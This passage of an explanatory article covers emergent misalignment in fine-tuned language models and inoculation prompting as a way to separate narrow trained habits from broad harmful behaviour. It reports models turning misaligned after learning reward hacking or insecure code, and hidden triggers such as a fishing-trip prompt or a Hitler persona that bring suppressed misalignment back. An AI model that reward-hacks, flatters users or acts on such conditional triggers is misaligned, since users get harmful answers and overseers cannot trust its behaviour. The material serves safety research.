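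Fine-tuning might also erase some of the safety training that developers add after pretraining. The pretrained model's behavior would then reappear without any new inference. Zhang and colleagues compared pretrained and misaligned models' answers to the same questions. Across two large question sets, the harmlessness scores of the two kinds of model had an average correlation of about 0.30, which accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation in scores. Even this correlation could arise because some questions are likely to get harmful answers from any model. Erased safety training may contribute, but it is unlikely to be the main explanation.

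### Asking for the unwanted behavior

If the link can be broken, developers should be able to train the narrow behavior without the broad one. In 2025, two teams independently developed a simple way to attempt this, called inoculation prompting. Developers include a request for the unwanted behavior in the prompt during fine-tuning, then leave the request out when people use the model.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) first tested the method on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 normally learned both habits. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. The paper then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, examples of reward hacking, and odd tastes in art and music, all of which cause emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training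 prompts greatly reduced the misalignment in all three cases. The models still learned the narrow behavior and showed it without the prompt, so training had separated insecure code from broad misalignment, at least under ordinary conditions.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the parameters to produce it. This could work because the loss pushes up the score of the behavior in a training example in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that behavior. If the model would act maliciously 1 percent of the time without the instruction and 90 percent with it, the instruction cuts the push to about a tenth, because 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.10.

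If this explanation is right, an instruction will work only if it brings out the unwanted behavior. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, a prompt that resembled a successful one but did not mention flawed code did not work. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, compared many instructions. In four of five cases, the more strongly an instruction brought out the behavior before training, the better it worked, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth case, none of the instructions brought out the behavior, so the comparison was uninformative.

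The wild radish breeders selected against a correlation by choosing plants with unusual combinations of traits. Inoculation is more like giving every spider a hormone that makes it generally aggressive, then breeding from the spiders that attack prey fastest. Inherited general aggression would add little under these conditions, so selection would act mainly on genes that affect hunting alone. After the treatment stopped, the descendants should hunt quickly without being so aggressive toward males. Soligo and colleagues' penalty is closer to ordinary selection against a correlation, because it directly opposes the broad change while the loss still rewards the narrow one.

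Inoculation prompting is not reliable. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on examples in which it praised users and agreed with their correct answers. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's later tendency to agree with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. In two of the team's four settings, preliminary results suggested that inoculation also became less effective with longer training. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely learned to reject a user's false claim and give the right answer, which requires more than suppressing agreement.

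Approving of cheating during reinforcement learning is also a form of inoculation. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it cut misalignment in Anthropic's models by 75 to 90 percent. It did not help in the UK AI Security Institute's experiments.

### Separation or a hidden trigger

Even when inoculation works, it may only hide the misalignment, as training on mixtures of insecure code and good answers did. *Conditional misalignment* reports the same weakness in several methods of preventing the broad shift.

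| Training | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers, prompts resembling training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code mixed with good answers (GPT-4o) | Under 0.4% | 22% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good answers (GPT-4o) | About 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Insecure code as course material (GPT-4.1) | Near 0 | 7% |
| Wrong trivia answers with inoculation (GPT-4.1) | Near 0 | 22% |

The triggers can be harmless in themselves. GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20 percent of which were poisonous fish dishes. It then gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. The misaligned behavior went well beyond recipes. In biological terms, the model had become more plastic, but poisoning food was still correlated with other harmful behavior in the fishing setting.

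An instruction with the opposite meaning can also trigger the trained behavior. One set of GPT-4.1 models learned to adopt Hitler's persona from examples paired with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without an instruction, most of them rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. With the training instruction they did so nearly every time, and some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behavior when they produce internal activations closer to those of the training prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) replaced the ordinary wording with a special token and found that negating the instruction often still produced misaligned behavior.

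Simple tests of inoculation prompting are hard to interpret. Riché and Warncke (2026) argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that part of the apparent effect comes from the difference between training and test prompts. A model can tie everything it learned to the training prompt, including the behavior its developers wanted. If the unwanted behavior disappears under the test prompt and the wanted one weakens too, training may have tied both to the training prompt without separating them from each other.

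Several newer methods reduce the problem. When a model trained on its own wrong trivia answers instead of another model's, the rate of misalignment under the exact training prompt fell from about 22 to 12 percent, and harmless or opposite versions of the prompt no longer caused misalignment. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that inoculating only part of the data reduced the unwanted trait in all 36 comparisons under prompts without a request for it, and the reduction was clear in 33.

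Instead of a prompt, Riché and colleagues used an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained to produce the unwanted trait. They attached it during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. With the basic version, they found no new triggers in the three settings they checked by hand, and an automated search also found none. Because the adapter is gone when people use the model, there is no training prompt to imitate.

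The adapters could separate behaviors that always occurred together. In one test, every training answer was in French encoded with a cipher that the model did not know. The adapter supplied the cipher during fine-tuning. Afterwards, the models could speak French but had not reliably learned the cipher, although the training data contained no unencoded French. Ordinary inoculation failed because a prompt could not bring out an ability the model lacked.

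Breeders can judge how strongly a genetic correlation resists selection by how much it slows the response they want. The nearest equivalent here is how much of a wanted trait a model loses when training suppresses an unwanted one. Across nine settings, methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly generally kept less of the wanted one. A penalty on changes elsewhere, similar to the one Soligo and colleagues used, had the worst overall balance between the two, but the uncertainty was large and the ranking of methods varied among settings.

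This loss is only a rough measure of the link, because some of it comes from the method. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaced the description of the unwanted trait with a newly learned token that users cannot type. Typing the trait's English name then brought back misalignment in at most 8 percent of answers, compared with 12 to 32 percent after another form of inoculation. But in one model, OLMo, the wanted habit of adding historical background appeared in only 15 to 49 percent of answers, compared with about 50 percent under the other method. Models trained on the same examples without the learned token kept the habit, so the token caused the loss.

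Many of these tests also paired traits that had no obvious connection before fine-tuning, such as speaking French and giving dangerous advice. Separating them shows that a model need not learn everything its examples have in common. It is weaker evidence about links that pretraining may have built, such as the one between hiding flaws in code and harming people in other ways. Tan and colleagues' insecure-code experiment is more relevant to those links, because their models kept writing insecure code while misaligned answers became rare. But a prompt about writing secure code could still bring the misalignment back.
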